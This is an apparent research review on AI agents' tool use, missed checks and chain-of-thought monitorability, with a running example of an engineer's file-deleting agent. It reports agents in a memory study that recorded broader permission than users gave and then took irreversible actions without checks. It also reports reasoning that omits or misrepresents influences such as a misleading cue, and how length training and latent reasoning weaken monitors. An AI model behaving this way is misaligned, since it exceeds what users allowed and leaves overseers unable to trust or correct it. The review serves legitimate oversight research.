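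with a score of 1 if both sets are empty. If a task needs only the scheduler and the agent also searches the web, it scores 0.5. On a task that needs no tools, a single call brings the score to zero. Here are the average scores of five models:

| Model | Tools needed: actual calls | No tools needed: stated judgment | No tools needed: actual calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 94.2% | 58.5% |
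| GPT-5.5 | 93.9% | 68.1% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 96.2% | 44.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.9% | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% | 41.0% | 31.6% |

When a task required tools, every model scored above 96 percent at identifying which ones, but some then failed to call them. When a task required none, most models made calls anyway, including many that had correctly said they needed no tool. Checking only final answers can miss these unnecessary calls. Qwen3-Max completed 96 percent of the tasks that needed no tools, but it called a tool on about four in five of them. However, the labels for whether a task needs tools are the same for every model, and a model that translates poorly may be right to use a translation tool. Li and colleagues also selected tasks using example runs generated by GPT-5, which may have favored that model.

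The same problem appears in a complete agent. Mia and Amini used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide on tool calls and three different models to write the final answers. The agent averaged 0.39 calls per problem on MATH-500, where outside information rarely helps, and 0.93 per task on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that often requires looking things up. It spent about 35 seconds per MATH-500 problem deciding on tool calls, compared with 11 seconds per GAIA task.

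The three models got between 49.8 and 92.4 percent of the mathematics right, but no more than 12.1 percent of GAIA. The judge found too much reasoning in 68 percent of the Qwen model's runs on MATH-500 and too little in 8 percent. On GAIA, it found too much in 38 percent and too little in 37 percent. Every run with too little reasoning ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. But the models could write only 4,096 tokens, and Phi-4-reasoning reached that limit on 164 of the 165 GAIA tasks. The limit may have cut its reasoning short in many of those runs. One model made all the tool decisions, so the results also don't show whether the answering models would have chosen better.

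Some models lose accuracy just because a tool is available. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that couldn't help. Correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent, although two models were almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, even though it called the tool only 7.8 percent of the time. For example, it could identify an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding a sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4 percent, but such instructions also led models to skip some calls they needed.

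Developers can also train models to choose better when to call tools. *AdaVDR* (2026) trains an agent to research questions about videos, giving extra weight to calls that retrieve useful information the agent can't recover without them. This raised the share of necessary calls from 54.6 to 76.2 percent on one test and from 53.2 to 74.5 percent on another. These figures cover only the calls the agent made, so they don't show how many necessary calls it skipped.

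## Important implications that a model never draws

Researchers can count unnecessary tool calls because they appear in the record of a run. But when a model never considers a check it needed, the record looks the same as if the task had required none. Researchers have therefore set up situations in which they know what the model should infer, and tested whether it does.

### Having enough to go on

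Once the engineer's agent has the list of files and the ninety-day rule, it has everything it needs for the graded task. If the list lacked the dates, the agent would have to find them or fail, so training that rewards results also teaches it to look for missing inputs. But such training gives it no reason to look for anything that would count against finishing, such as a live job that reads the tax table. The agent doesn't need to know about that job to finish, and finding it could only lose the agent its reward. A policy trained this way stops as soon as it has enough for the graded task.

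If this is right, a model should notice missing information when it can't answer without it, but overlook the same gap when something usable fills it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this on four Gemma and Qwen models with about 2 to 26 billion parameters. Each question combined a school arithmetic problem with a premise that the problem didn't support. In one example, the problem gave no prices, but the question asked for a total in dollars. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it had no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

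When the unsupported premise was usable rather than useless, the models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the question couldn't be answered and 9 to 37 points more likely to give an answer. With premises about a person named in the problem, the smallest Gemma model flagged 85 percent of the questions with useless premises and 55 percent of those with usable ones. The largest flagged 91 and 79 percent.

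Madiraju points out that accepting such a premise can be legitimate. "Given that" introduces an assumption to reason from, and the instructions didn't tell the models to reject premises that appeared only in the question, so they didn't fail a check they had been asked to make. The result shows only that whether they mention a gap depends a good deal on whether they have something to fill it with. Mentioning it matters more when the premise comes from a search result or another agent, because a model shouldn't assume something is true just because it appears in one of those sources.

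Another test makes the charitable reading less plausible. Madiraju gave the smallest Gemma model a chain of thought in which one intermediate number was either missing or wrong. The model could have checked a wrong number against the problem, but it flagged the error in only about a third of cases. When a number late in the chain was missing, the model still reached the right answer 98 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when the number was wrong. The 13 models that Aravindan and Kejriwal tested also lost far more accuracy to wrong steps than to missing ones.

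Telling the model to check the question first may not fix this problem. Madiraju instructed the same small model to label each question "ANSWER", "ASK" or "REJECT" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 percent, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 percent. This was one prompt on one small model, and a better prompt or a stronger model might do well. But *Just Do It!?* (2025) also found that prompts had limited success with nine leading models of the time, which often pursued goals on a computer regardless of whether those goals were safe or feasible.

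### Judges and missing steps

A developer could instead have a second model look for omissions. Madiraju gave the four models worked solutions and asked whether the answer followed. They accepted 78 to 99 percent of the solutions that were missing a required calculation. The 99 percent figure is not very informative, because that model called almost everything valid. The 26-billion-parameter judge was more discriminating. It rejected 2 percent of intact solutions and 29 percent of those with an invented fact, but only 5 percent of those with a missing step.

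The judge can find an invented fact by reading the text, but to notice a missing step it has to work out what the solution needed. Passing these solutions is defensible if a reader can easily fill in the step, since the question was whether the answer followed, not whether the working was complete. But a judge that passes solutions with missing steps would be of little use for catching undrawn implications. The agent's comparison of forty dates contains no false statement, so the judge would have to consider live jobs unprompted to notice the omission.

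### Looking for evidence against an action

An agent can also check its work carefully but check the wrong things. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent correctly confirms the amount and the guest list, but it misses a message in which one guest canceled.

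The BlackSwan system runs a check before any action that would change something. The model first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong. It then looks for evidence, using only calls that can't change anything. If the evidence confirms any item on the list, the model has to propose a different action. The model writes the list before looking for evidence so that it can't limit itself to doubts it expects to settle easily.

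They tested this on AppWorld, a collection of nine simulated apps in which agents run errands such as managing email and calendars. On the 417 harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning completed 58 percent without any verification. It completed 64 percent with their version of ACCORD, a rival system that looks for evidence supporting the action, and 85 percent with BlackSwan. (ACCORD's developers report 70 percent for their own version.) A comparison with reasoning switched off separates the two ideas in BlackSwan:

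| What the model considers | Writes the list before checking | Writes no list |
|---|---|---|
| How the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true for it to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults helped only when the model wrote them down first, and writing the list made more difference than what was on it.

ACCORD's instructions are to "default to APPROVE" unless it observes a violation. In 53 percent of its failures, it never checked the app where the mistake was, compared with 11 percent for BlackSwan. On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an agent without verification, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

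BlackSwan would make the engineer's agent describe how deleting the forty files could go wrong, and a likely answer is that a job may still read one of them. The stopped backup is harder to catch because the agent proposes no action on that file, so there is nothing to check. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that verifying proposed actions is least suited to catching omissions. Even so, BlackSwan left 16 required changes undone per hundred tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD.

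### Information in plain view

The agent that missed the stopped backup could see the file's name and date. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to a much more conspicuous clue, a complete solution to each task placed where the agent would probably come across it. In AppWorld, the solution was available through a command whose documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw this documentation in 97.5 percent of attempts and used the command in 0.5 percent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution file in about 80 percent of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 percent.

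To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had another model read what two of them wrote each time they saw the solution. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion, and in most cases the reasoning never mentioned the solution. When the solution appeared in the user's request instead, agents used it and solved many more tasks. The lack of any mention doesn't prove that a network ignored the solution, but that seems the most likely explanation here.

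More reasoning helped in some settings. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11 percent of attempts at low effort and 37 percent at high effort, but on AppWorld it almost never used it at any level. Agents with a special file-editing tool completed more software tasks but made less use of the solutions they found. The problem would be hard to detect from an ordinary score. The model completed 40.5 percent of AppWorld tasks without a solution available and 43.1 percent with one, and a developer who saw only the second figure could not tell that the agent had ignored the solution.

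Sometimes an agent can take a consideration into account but doesn't until something brings it up. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for users who didn't mention animals. In one scenario, a user wants a cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. On average, 65 percent of the options avoided exploiting animals, but the models chose one of these between 19 and 65 percent of the time. Choosing a harmful option doesn't necessarily mean that a model disregarded animals, because that option was always the closest match to the request and the user may have wanted it.

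One of the two sets of instructions described a travel company that favors what is good for "the people, animals, and places" on a trip. With it, the models avoided exploitation 17 to 77 points more often than with the other set, and 48 points more often on average. Some of this may be obedience, but the gain shows that a general statement of values can change choices without naming any particular outing. An engineer could similarly write "We care about the systems that depend on this server", which might lead the model to consider live jobs even if she hadn't thought of them.

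Training is a more lasting way to get models to draw these implications, but nobody has a reliable method. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of training examples meant to make agents heed what they found, and none worked. Another approach is to penalize side effects. AppWorld's tests can already do this in part, because they detect changes that the task didn't call for.

Training rewards a check for hazards only if enough tasks contain them. Under the penalty of 0.0003 per token that Aggarwal and Welleck used, a 100-token check lowers the reward by 0.03. If missing a hazard forfeits one point, the check raises the expected reward only when more than 3 percent of tasks contain a hazard that it would catch. Many real hazards are rarer than that and much more harmful, so a developer would have to include them in training more often than they occur in practice or increase the penalty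 for missing them. Either change could produce an agent that checks too much. A test for side effects would also miss the stopped backup, because the agent didn't change anything about it.

### Offering models the evidence

A model may also skip a check it knows about. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, studied this with a benchmark called SAFE. The model plays a professional about to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with an assistant for emergency triage. The prompt tells the model that it can inspect evidence first, but it can also launch immediately. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and a halted launch earns nothing.

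There are 900 scenarios, covering every combination of five professional fields and these features:

- *Probability.* The chance that inspection reveals a problem is 10, 40 or 70 percent.
- *Severity.* Past problems have been negligible (a documentation error with no functional impact), low, medium, or high (a bias against a protected group).
- *Cost.* Inspection costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or else it triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project.
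- *Presentation.* The prompt offers a named report, says that a named report may exist in the records, or mentions only general background records.

Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic faced each scenario five times. These are the shares of runs in which they inspected a report that the prompt offered by name:

| Model | Overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% probability | 70% probability |
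|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity had the largest effect on how often models inspected. They also inspected less when inspection required more points, except for Opus, which inspected nearly everything. The threat of a mandatory review made models inspect more, and every model except o3 then inspected almost always. Presentation had little effect overall, with results unchanged in 74 to 97 percent of matched scenarios.

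Models that inspected halted the launch in 88 to 100 percent of the cases where the finding was serious enough to require it. Opus inspected most often but halted after the smallest share of its inspections, 53 percent, compared with 71 percent for o3. Tafveez concludes that seeking evidence and acting cautiously on it are separate traits. That may be true, but these halt rates are weak evidence for it, because Opus also inspected many scenarios with nothing serious to find. If it had halted for every medium or high finding and no others, its rate would have been about 52 percent.

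### How often a model should inspect

Tafveez doesn't calculate which inspections are worth their cost, but the payoffs make a simple calculation possible. Assume that a problem always makes the launch fail if the model doesn't inspect, and always leads it to halt if it does. With p for the probability of a problem and c for the cost of inspecting, the expected scores are

skip: 100 × (1 − p) − 150 × p

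inspect: 100 × (1 − p) − c

and inspection is worth the difference, 150p − c. Before subtracting the cost, that is 15 points when p is 0.1, 60 when it is 0.4 and 105 when it is 0.7. A model that maximizes its score would therefore pay 10 points to inspect at the lowest probability, but not 30. At the middle probability it would pay 30 and be indifferent at 60, and at the highest it would always inspect.

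Severity isn't in this formula, because a failed launch loses 150 points whatever the cause. Yet severity moved the models more than probability did. That looks like a mistake until one reads the prompts. A documentation error that affects no users will hardly make a launch fail, so the first assumption is too strong. Let f be the chance that a launch fails if it goes ahead with the problem. Launching anyway then has an expected score of 100 − 250f, which is worse than halting only if f is above 0.4. The value of inspecting becomes

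p × (250f − 100) − c if f is above 0.4, and −c otherwise.

For a documentation error, f is close to zero and inspection can't change the decision, so the model should skip it unless it is free. The prompts don't state f, but they describe the problem's severity, and it is reasonable to estimate f from that. With that estimate, o3's 15 percent for negligible problems is closer to the best policy than Opus's 85 percent.

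The small effect of probability is also less strange. Suppose that medium- and high-severity problems always cause failure and milder ones never do. The best policy, averaged across the four costs in points, then inspects for serious problems half the time when p is 0.1 and every time when p is 0.7. Probability makes no difference for the harmless problems, so the overall inspection rate should rise by 25 percentage points. The rates of the three models that weren't near the ceiling rose by 13 to 21. This doesn't prove that the models inspected in the right scenarios, but averages like these can't show that they neglected probability.

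The same assumptions give the average score of some simple rules, again leaving out the mandatory review:

| Rule | Serious problems | Harmless problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Always inspect | 35 | 75 | 55 |
| Inspect only if the problem would be serious | 35 | 100 | 67.5 |
| Best choice in each scenario | 40 | 100 | 70 |

Inspecting by default barely beats never inspecting, because half of the possible problems are harmless and an inspection takes away 25 points on average. Requiring a check when the stakes exceed a threshold does almost as well as the best policy. But 150 points is a modest loss for a faulty triage system. If a failure lost 1,500 points, never inspecting would average −540 on serious problems, while always inspecting would still average 35. Inspecting by default is worthwhile when the losses are large and nobody can tell the serious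 problems from the harmless ones beforehand.

SAFE states the severity in the prompt, but an agent at work has to judge the stakes itself. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that being told to skip confirmation on minor tasks can make agents less cautious when the stakes are high. Agents did minor programming chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. They wrote notes for later sessions, in which they faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, including a $1.2 million payment run. Agents with no note took an irreversible action without the necessary check in less than 1 percent of runs. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task.

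No one had told the agents to skip checks that they could run without bothering the user, but they skipped those too. Liang and colleagues compared 599 notes with what the users had said and found that 93 percent recorded broader permission than the users had given, turning permission to skip checks on one chore into a rule for everything.

A required check is safer if software outside the model enforces it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that inspects every action before it runs and blocks those it can't carry out validly and unambiguously. It doesn't check whether the change is a good idea, so it would let the agent delete the tax table as long as the command named the right file. The engineer's company could add a rule that blocks any deletion until the agent has queried the scheduler. That would protect the payroll regardless of what was in the agent's notes, but only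 from deletions made without that query.

### What moves the decision and what the model mentions

The models in SAFE also had to explain each choice in a few sentences. A classifier labeled 92 to 100 percent of the explanations for inspecting, and almost all of those for skipping, as weighing costs against benefits. These labels are weak evidence of how the models decided, because the prompts were full of numbers to compare and the classifier's rules gave this label to almost any explanation that compared two things.

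To test what influenced the models' choices, Tafveez took selected scenarios where a model had skipped the inspection, changed one feature and ran them again. Removing the cost made the models inspect in 91 to 100 percent of these cases, and raising the severity did so in 79 to 100 percent. Raising the probability to 70 percent changed only 9 percent of o3's choices, 19 percent of GPT-5.5's and 30 percent of Sonnet's, but 66 percent of Opus's.

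Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in over 90 percent of its new explanations, even though it usually still skipped. Tafveez treats this as a mismatch between stated and actual reasons, but it may not be one. People often mention a consideration that isn't strong enough to change their minds, and a higher chance of a harmless problem shouldn't change anyone's mind.

The opposite mismatch, in which an explanation omits something that influenced the decision, is more worrying because a monitor that relied on explanations would often miss what changed the decision. Presenting vague background records as a named report changed 48 to 80 percent of the selected decisions, but only 20 to 68 percent of the new explanations mentioned the change. These cases came from scenarios where presentation had already seemed to matter, so the effect is much smaller in general. The new wording also described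 the probability and severity slightly differently, which may explain some of the effect.

### Wilful ignorance

People sometimes avoid evidence because they would rather not know. The best-known demonstration is a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, which *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) describes and repeats. One player chose between taking $6 and leaving another player $1, or giving both of them $5. When the payoffs were visible, 74 percent chose the even split. In a second version, a coin toss had decided whether to swap the other player's payoffs. If they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both players. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't. When the payoffs hadn't been swapped, only 37 percent chose the even split.

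The usual explanation is that not knowing gives people "moral wiggle room". Someone who hasn't looked can take the $6 and still think of herself as fair. To test whether people were merely avoiding the effort of a click, Larson and Capra made looking and not looking equally easy. In their small experiment, 53 percent still chose not to know. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

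If models behaved like this, they should inspect less when finding a problem would oblige them to fix it. Tafveez tested this on 50 scenarios by varying the cost of inspection and the duties that came with it. These are some of the inspection rates:

| | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty to fix problems that may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
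| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The potential loss of points had by far the largest effect. When the prompt kept the duty but didn't mention delay or cancellation, o3 inspected 86 percent of the time and Sonnet 96 percent. So most of what looked like avoiding a duty was a response to the threat of losing the launch and its 100 points. GPT-5.5 and Opus inspected more often when they had a duty, even one that would lose them 60 points, perhaps because the duty made inspecting look like part of the procedure. In the classified explanations for skipping, the models never said that it was better not to know, though they could have left out such a motive.

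The first row is the closest to the experiment with people, because the information was free and the model could choose how to use it. The models always looked, while about half the people didn't. But the hidden fact in the human experiment affected only the other player's money. In SAFE, a hidden problem can lower the model's score by 150 points, so even a model trying only to maximize its score would have reason to look. A closer test would hide a harm to somebody else that didn't change the score. For example, losing the tax table wouldn't change the score if the grader counted only old files.

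People sometimes stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), the same participants made several kinds of choice. When they divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5 percent chose not to see what the charity would get. When they divided it between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4 percent still left one payoff hidden. Even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5 percent didn't check which it was. A third of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was involved did so in all three situations, which suggests inattention more than selfishness. An agent that stops looking once it can finish its task is probably more like these participants than like someone who wants an excuse.

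## Implications that a model uses but does not write or report

A model that wrote 2,000 tokens about a problem may write only 800 after training for brevity. Some of the missing text was probably padding, such as a fourth check of the same sum. Some of it may have been steps that the model no longer takes, or steps that it still takes without writing them down. If it still takes them, a reader of the shorter text misses part of the basis for the answer.

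For some problems, researchers can easily tell whether a model skipped steps or did them without writing them down. Suppose the model now answers that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21 without writing a single division. A researcher can give it hundreds of new pairs of numbers and allow it no written steps. If its answers are usually right, the network must be doing the work internally, and if they are usually wrong, it has stopped doing the work. This test doesn't work for the engineer's agent, because the agent picks out the same forty files whether or not it infers that a live job may need one of them. In such cases, researchers measure how well the model's written reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do, or how well it reveals something that influenced the model.

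### Predicting a model from its reasoning

Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects what determines the model's answers. Nobody can observe that directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measure it through prediction. An observer, which is another language model, sees a question and the model's answer to it, and predicts the model's answer to a similar question. It does this once without the model's reasoning on the first question and once with it. If a_no and a_CoT are the shares of correct predictions without and with the reasoning, the normalized simulatability gain is

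NSG = (a_CoT − a_no) / (1 − a_no).

Suppose the observer knows that the engineer's agent deleted the tax table from one folder, and has to predict whether it will delete a price list from another. Over many such pairs of cases, the observer is right 70 percent of the time without seeing the agent's reasoning and 79 percent of the time with it. Seeing the reasoning adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30 percent.

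No observer can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next. If the model gives its most common answer 90 percent of the time, even the best possible observer will be right only 90 percent of the time, and the NSG can't exceed 20/30, or 67 percent. If the model's consistency falls to 85 percent, the NSG can't exceed 50 percent, even if the reasoning is as informative as before.

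### Detecting an influence

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect one particular property of the model's behavior. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score it by

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

(This is a team at OpenAI, not the Guan and colleagues who measured overthinking.) The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of the other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Accuracy would be a worse measure, because a monitor that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate if the behavior occurs in one run in a hundred.

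To calculate the score, researchers need to know which runs have the property. This is easy when every correct solution to a mathematics problem needs one of a few theorems, because a model that gets the answer right must have used one, and the monitor can look for it in the text. It is harder to know what influenced a choice, because nobody can tell from a single run whether the model would have chosen differently without that influence. Guan and colleagues therefore compare many runs with the influence to many without it.

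Take the test in which an investigator renames the tax table. Suppose the agent skips the scheduler query in 60 of 100 runs when the file name contains "tax", and in 20 of 100 when the name is dull. The name raises the rate by 40 points, so it accounts for at least 40 of the 60 skips, or two thirds. If the monitor reads the reasoning from those 60 runs and attributes half of the skips to the name,

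true positive rate = 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75,

with a cap of 1. There are two true negative rates, one for runs with the dull name and one for runs where the agent saw "tax" but made the query anyway. If both are 0.9,

g-mean² = 0.75 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.675.

This calculation is lenient because it assumes the name caused only two thirds of the skips, which is the minimum. If the name caused more, the monitor missed more than the score reflects. Deciding by coin toss would also score 0.375 here instead of 0.25.

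Chance can also distort the score by making an influence seem to have an effect when it has none. The same OpenAI team released a filter for such cases in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). To address this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues use 60 percent of the runs to choose questions and the other 40 percent to calculate the score.

Both measures leave out something the engineer cares about. In the OpenAI tests of influence, the monitor's prompt states the influence, so the monitor doesn't have to identify live jobs itself. Both measures also cover only the model's answers and actions. The agent's remark that the nightly backup has probably stopped doesn't change which files it deletes, so training could remove every such remark without lowering either score.

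### What length training did to faithfulness

Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether training for brevity forces models to compress their reasoning and leave out parts an observer needs, a worry for which they cite Korbak and others. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition problems with each of the three length rules: a cut-off, an exact target and a penalty for length relative to the model's other attempts.

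They measured faithfulness on seven tasks that had nothing to do with mathematics. In six, the model predicted something from a description of a person, such as whether an employee would quit or a patient had diabetes. In the seventh, it chose which group of people a self-driving car should spare. Three other models acted as observers. These are the NSG scores:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
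|---|---|---|---|
| Before length training | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Cut-off | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group-relative penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| Exact target, set to 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Exact target, set to 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Exact target, set to 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but that count overstates how general the result is, because the settings come from only nine trained models. The three models with an exact target appear three times each and account for eight of the 11 falls. The cut-off lowered faithfulness in one of three models, and the group-relative penalty lowered it in two of three.

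Shorter reasoning was not the main problem. The group-relative penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning to only about 350 tokens, yet its NSG rose. On two of the three models, the longest target gave the lowest score.

Most of the loss came from inconsistent answers. Across the 15 settings, changes in NSG correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Part of this correlation is built into the measure, since a less consistent model has a lower maximum NSG. In eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, the lower maximum explained more than half of the decline. But for Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, it explained only about a quarter, so the reasoning itself probably became less informative in those two settings.

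The clearest case is Olmo3-7B on diabetes. Before length training, the model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99 percent of the rest, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with an exact length target, and with that target set to 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91 percent of runs for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones, though its reasoning still emphasized glucose. Its consistency on this task fell from 99.4 to 83.5 percent, and its NSG fell from 76.7 to 11.8.

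This makes the written reason a poor guide to what the model will do next, but it doesn't show that the model has another, unwritten reason. A language model picks each token partly at random, so two runs can end differently without any hidden inference. I would therefore not read the 11 falls as 11 cases of reasoning becoming hidden.

The cases where the model answered the second question differently from the first give better evidence of a missing reason. An explanation is most useful in these cases, but reading the reasoning made observers 2 to 3 points worse at predicting the second answer, even before any length training. In one pair, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, which was low for the first and medium for the second. Olmo3-7B answered no for the first patient and yes for the second, although its reasoning about the first had set genetic risk aside and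 settled on glucose. All three observers that read this reasoning predicted no for the second patient, and all three that hadn't read it predicted yes. Length training made observers worse at such cases by another 3 to 8 points in ten of the 15 settings.

### What it did to monitorability

Monitorability held up better. In one test, the model helped a user make a decision after reading about the user's views in either a summary or raw material such as emails. The monitor had to determine whether the model had adjusted its answer to please the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original model it was trained from, although some wrote 70 percent less. Even the shortest reasoning usually began by summarizing the user's profile.

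In the other test, the researchers added a misleading sentence, such as "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as D" where D was wrong, to each of 150 medical questions. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with a 512-token target lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Models tended to lose more when training had shortened their reasoning more from its original length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with a cut-off, but scored 0.49 against 0.83.

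The heavily shortened reasoning obscured the misleading sentence's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the sentence. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that 40 percent ignored it, up from 6 percent before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds, in 37 percent of responses, up from 11 percent. A reader could find the sentence in that reasoning and still misunderstand why the model gave its answer.

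Undetected cases can also become more common while a monitor's detection rate stays the same. After training with the group-relative penalty, the sentence about frequent diagnoses raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the suggested answer by 39 percentage points, up from 25. If a monitor missed a tenth of these cases both times, it would miss about four per hundred questions instead of two or three.

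The worry about length is partly right, because moderate pressure left most influences visible but heavy pressure removed some of them. Earlier results are also mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, while Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. None of these results cover agents on long tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to include some, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough to test.

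Further training may restore some monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. The stage needs no monitor or labeled examples. It improved monitorability in a model whose reasoning had become hard to monitor because of compression, and in two models with different problems. My reservation is that text can predict an action without explaining it. For example, "I will now delete all forty files" strongly predicts the agent's next action but contains nothing about live jobs.

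### Longer reasoning and smaller models

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability in OpenAI's models at different effort settings, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Monitorability tended to rise as the models reasoned for longer. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only tool calls and final answers. When the monitor had only actions or short reasoning, monitorability was generally quite low.

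This is compatible with the finding that Olmo3-7B could write more than Qwen3-8B and still be harder to monitor. Both studies suggest that a model becomes harder to monitor when it writes less than it otherwise would, but neither shows that some fixed number of tokens is enough to monitor every model.

Guan and colleagues also compared large models reasoning briefly with smaller models reasoning for longer. A developer who runs a large model at low effort can often switch to a smaller one at higher effort, get about the same ability or slightly less, and gain a good deal of monitorability. The smaller model uses more computation in total, which they call a "monitorability tax". For example, a smaller model that used a quarter as much computation per token but wrote eight times as many tokens would use twice as much computation overall.

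Small models may be easier to monitor because less of their reasoning fits inside the network, but this comparison changes size and effort together, and more effort raises monitorability on its own. The practical advice is the same either way. The cheapest way to get a given level of ability may leave a monitor the least to read, and a developer who compares only scores and prices wouldn't notice.

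In another experiment, they asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning it wrote in reply. This substantially improved monitorability in many tests. Follow-up questions are less helpful for finding out whether the engineer's agent thought of live jobs at the time, because an agent that had never considered them would probably work out the answer when asked, "Could a scheduled job still read any of these files?"

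### Solving problems without written steps

Models can also come to write less of their reasoning without any pressure on length, because they no longer need the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a model can solve more problems with no chain of thought when its base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. The base model is the model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Some changes to the network's design also raised this ability.

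Lowering perplexity is a large part of what developers are trying to do, so this loss comes with ordinary progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence for the same link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. draganover also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. Results can return to earlier layers without being written as tokens, so such a model can carry out a longer series of dependent steps without producing any text.

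*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives the figures for mathematics. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the model takes.

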